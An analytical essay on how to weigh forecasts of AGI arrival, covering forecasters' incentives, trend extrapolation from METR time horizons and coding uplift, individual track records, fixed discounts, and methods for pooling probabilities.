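Forecasters have recently done better on the wider economy than on capability. Todd points out that he and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Use and sales have grown somewhat faster than forecast. Most LEAP panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. So readers can infer little from a forecast of AGI in 2029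 about how many people will have jobs that year. Altman's statement that he can imagine AI doing 30–40% of today's economic tasks "in the not very distant future" is a forecast of use with no date.

### What the forecaster can see and stands to gain

AI company leaders see models before the public does. Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI had built models more advanced than GPT-5 but lacked the infrastructure to release them. This access should help leaders forecast next year's products, just as managers forecast their own companies' earnings well when the result depends on their own decisions. It helps less with forecasting AGI, because no company has an AGI system to test yet.

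Hassabis also has a commercial reason to name an early date. He runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind's biology research and raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. It has not yet tested a drug in people, and investors will value it more highly if they expect AI to transform science soon. But his incentives are mixed, because he also told the Wall Street Journal that bad regulation is worse than none, and talk of imminent AGI encourages governments to regulate hastily. Brockman's incentives are simpler. Declaring AGI had contractual consequences under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, but it no longer does. Siegler concludes that the term has become marketing and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it.

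The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI, but it wants governments and companies to pause or slow development, and short timelines strengthen that case. Greenpeace was in a similar position on solar power. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. This counts in the group's favour, because a campaigner who cared only about persuading people would not have published a later date.

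The panelists have the least to gain, and most of them see only public information. A motive is a good reason to check a forecast more carefully, but it doesn't prove that the forecast is wrong.

### Checking against a trend

METR's task time horizon gives a rough check on all these dates. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put its doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. By November 2026 it had fallen to 3.6 months, or about 110 days. If the horizon is now 40 hours, it must double 5.6 times to reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. That would happen in the summer of 2028 at the latest rate, around the end of 2028 at the 2025 rate, and in early 2030 at the historical rate.

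None of these is a date for AGI. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear which time horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. But the calculation shows what each forecaster has to believe. Hassabis's range fits the recent trend. An expert who forecasts 2050 must expect either that the trend will slow sharply, or that AI able to do a year's software work will need another two decades to master other jobs. Either could be true, and the expert should be able to say which they expect.

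A trend can't refute a forecast for 2050, though. METR's data cover about seven years. Under the simple error formula for Moore's law, when a trend is fitted to seven yearly steps, its typical error is more than six times as large 24 years ahead as two years ahead.

The AI Futures Project prefers to extend the trend in "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so its simplest model takes the uplift minus 1 and doubles that at a constant rate until the uplift reaches 20, its guess for an Automated Coder. The time needed is

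months = d × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

where u is today's uplift and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used 2 and 5 in August 2026, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. METR's unreliable follow-up trial implied an uplift of at most about 1.2. Starting there gives 33 months, or May 2029. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey. With that figure and the 3.5-month doubling time that the project derived from such surveys, the answer is nine months, or about May 2027. So the date moves by two years depending on whose estimate of the present a reader accepts, and METR's first trial showed how badly developers can misjudge their own speed.

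The project also extended trends in time horizons and in company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this as some reason for confidence. But the same people guessed the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

The AI Futures Project's past revisions are a guide to its uncertainty. Its December 2025 model put automated coding years later than it had previously forecast. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely. When a date has moved this much within a year, a reader should allow for errors of at least a few years in either direction.

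### Preferring a person's record to a group's reputation

A group's median forecast, such as "experts say 2050", doesn't show how much its members disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between the experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

A coding benchmark shows how much those differences can matter. In late 2025, the panel's median expert forecast a score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That score is noisy because it came from a small set of problems, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters,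 who had forecast at least 60% by 2030, were clearly more accurate. The institute now wants to identify the most accurate individuals and see what they believe about other subjects.

Todd, who is on the panel, has published such a record for himself. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, and a proof made with AI settled one, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon at 80% success was much closer than the panel's. He says his forecasts were too slow because he assumed progress would slow halfway back to its earlier trend and because he measured benchmark gains in points instead of ratios. Early in a test's life, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A record like this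 is more useful than the label "expert" because it shows which way someone errs and whether they have fixed the cause.

Reputation was a poor guide to accuracy on the same subject. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who forecast the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". But one correct bold forecast isn't a track record, since among many bold forecasters somebody is bound to be right.

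People who score a detailed forecast can also use the result to correct it. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power to delay it further.

### Why a fixed discount fails

Correcting each group's dates by a standard amount can give a range too wide to be much help. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise in six months takes six to eighteen, which means multiplying their waiting times by one to three. Applied to Hassabis, it turns two to three years into two to nine, or late 2028 to late 2035. The rule is also based on short promises during 18 months of fast progress, so it may not hold for a much longer forecast.

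The same rule would have made some executives' forecasts worse. OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026, but the discoveries were much larger. Intel sold about twenty times as many Pentium chips in 1995 as it had once expected.

Other groups have also erred in both directions. Energy specialists were too pessimistic about costs, while doctors running clinical trials were too optimistic about their own deadlines. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' greater optimism made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

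The direction of forecasting errors can change even within AI. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected progress too soon. Pushing every AI date back in response would have made the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 worse, because most of them were already too slow.

A standard correction can work when the same kind of forecast recurs and the reviewer has hundreds of past results, as with trial deadlines. Nobody has a set of resolved AGI forecasts from which to calculate a correction.

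### Finding the earliest claim that separates the forecasts

Two forecasters who disagree about 2050 usually also disagree about nearer-term events. The most useful claim for judging between them is one that will be settled soon, that outsiders can check, and to which they give very different probabilities.

The arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 is one possible test. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range is 50%. The panel's experts gave no figure for that date, but their 20% by 2039 suggests something like 2%. If a reader starts out trusting both equally and the AI arrives in time, the odds become 25 to 1 in the project's favour. If it doesn't, they become 0.50 to 0.98, which still gives the project about a 34% chance of having the better view. A miss would weaken the project's case but not refute it, because the project itself saw about an even chance of missing.

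Claims about AI research can be checked sooner, but the results may not settle the disagreement. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorses METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up. He argues that people who expect AGI late usually accept that AI could automate AI research. They doubt that the progress would carry over to other fields, where it may depend on data that is hard to collect. More evidence of faster AI research should therefore barely change their minds.

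A better test would compare progress on coding with progress on work that is hard to check automatically, such as designing useful experiments or judging arguments. METR's November update included a few tasks of the second kind, and AI did badly on some of them. If scores on such tasks rise through 2027 as quickly as coding scores did, people who expect a long delay will lose their main argument. If coding improves quickly and the other tasks barely improve, the AI Futures Project's forecast will look doubtful well before the end of 2028.

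### Pooling forecasts

A reader who can't decide whom to trust can combine the forecasts. For example, if three people give 70%, 30% and 15% for the same event by the same date, the median is 30% and the mean is 38%.

Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so the three forecasts have odds of 2.33, 0.43 and 0.18. Their product is 0.176, and its cube root is 0.56. That converts back to a probability of 0.56/1.56, or about 36%.

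The three methods differ most when somebody is nearly certain. If the third person says 1% instead of 15%, the median stays at 30% and the mean falls only to 34%, but the average of the odds falls to 18%. Averaging odds gives great weight to confident people, which is sensible if they have earned their confidence but harmful if they are like the finance chiefs whose ranges were far too narrow.

Pooling probabilities for a fixed date works better than pooling dates. If three forecasters predict AGI in 2028, in 2050 and never, their answers can't be averaged, but their probabilities of AGI by 2035 can.

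The arithmetic assumes that each forecast adds new evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many forecasters changed their dates at the same time after METR's report on Anthropic, including the AI Futures Project and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. If two more people join the three in the example, and both say 70% because they read the same report as the first, the median jumps from 30% to 70% and the mean rises to 51%, although nobody has learned anything new. Counting the three who read that report as one forecaster restores the original answer.

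Forecasters often move together in this way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks the dates predicted by well-known forecasters. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, after several had moved to later ones during 2025. They were all watching the same AI releases, so fifteen of their forecasts provide much less evidence than fifteen independent ones would.

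Pooling also fails when forecasters are predicting different events. Suppose the 70% is for AI that automates AI research by 2030, the 30% is for AI that can do all office work, and the 15% is for a product that most of the panel accepts as AGI. One person could hold all three views, since each event is harder than the last. The mean of 38% would then not be the probability of any one event. FutureSearch's author admits that its shared definition, that most purely cognitive labour can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than people offer, is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters included.

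### If AI speeds up its own development

All of this relies on past trends and past scores, and AI could make both useless by speeding up its own development. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic implies a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, which includes such effects, gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

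The size of the effect depends on whether the speed-up itself grows. If AGI is five years away at the historical pace, it would take 2.9 years at a constant 1.7 times that pace. If the pace instead starts at 1.7 times the historical pace and doubles every year, it would take 1.6 years. But if one of the five years consists of work that AI can't hurry, such as waiting for laboratory or hospital data, the accelerating case would take 2.4 years, and it could never take less than one, however fast the pace grows.

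In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the METR report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration needs a loop in which better AI does more research work, the extra work adds to total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. He finds the first link much stronger than he had thought. The second is less certain, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Progress has already doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power stopping it, which rules out the strongest version of this worry, but a shortage could still arrive later.

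Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's acceleration comes partly from extra computing power for experiments, not only from AI's own work. If so, progress would slow when growth in the chip supply slowed. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, also argues against runaway self-improvement. The blog's host introduces him as having predicted the boom in solar power and batteries long before most people understood it. That is a good record, but it concerns costs that fell steadily for decades, so it is weaker evidence about whether a process can become self-reinforcing.

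The objection is a good reason to widen the range of dates, especially towards earlier ones, but checking is still worthwhile because acceleration is measurable and the forecasts that rely on it come due soon. Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 just by extending the recent pace in a straight line. Their full model, adjusted to match the present speed-up, has a median of February 2027, and a trend in the gains that employees report gives mid-2028. Readers can see within about eighteen months which was closest.

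### Short-run scores and long-run risk

Forecasters who accurately predict next year's benchmark results may not be as accurate on larger questions. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The AI Digest survey also showed no link between accuracy and long-run views, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

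This limits what a forecaster's record can settle, but records may still be useful, because the tournament was a weak test of the connection. The groups' scores were very close, and most of the questions had little to do with why people disagree about AI risk. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think the last few human skills will take decades to automate. So readers should use scores to judge forecasts similar to the ones scored, and judge claims about 2100 mainly by their arguments.

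Experts and superforecasters don't always disagree about the long run. In a mid-2026 LEAP survey, both groups thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

Some decisions don't require choosing between forecasters. Suppose a precaution would cost a government $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if AI that outperforms all human experts arrives before 2028. The precaution is worth its cost if the chance of such AI arriving by then is above 1%, so a forecaster who says 50% and one who says 2% should both support it.
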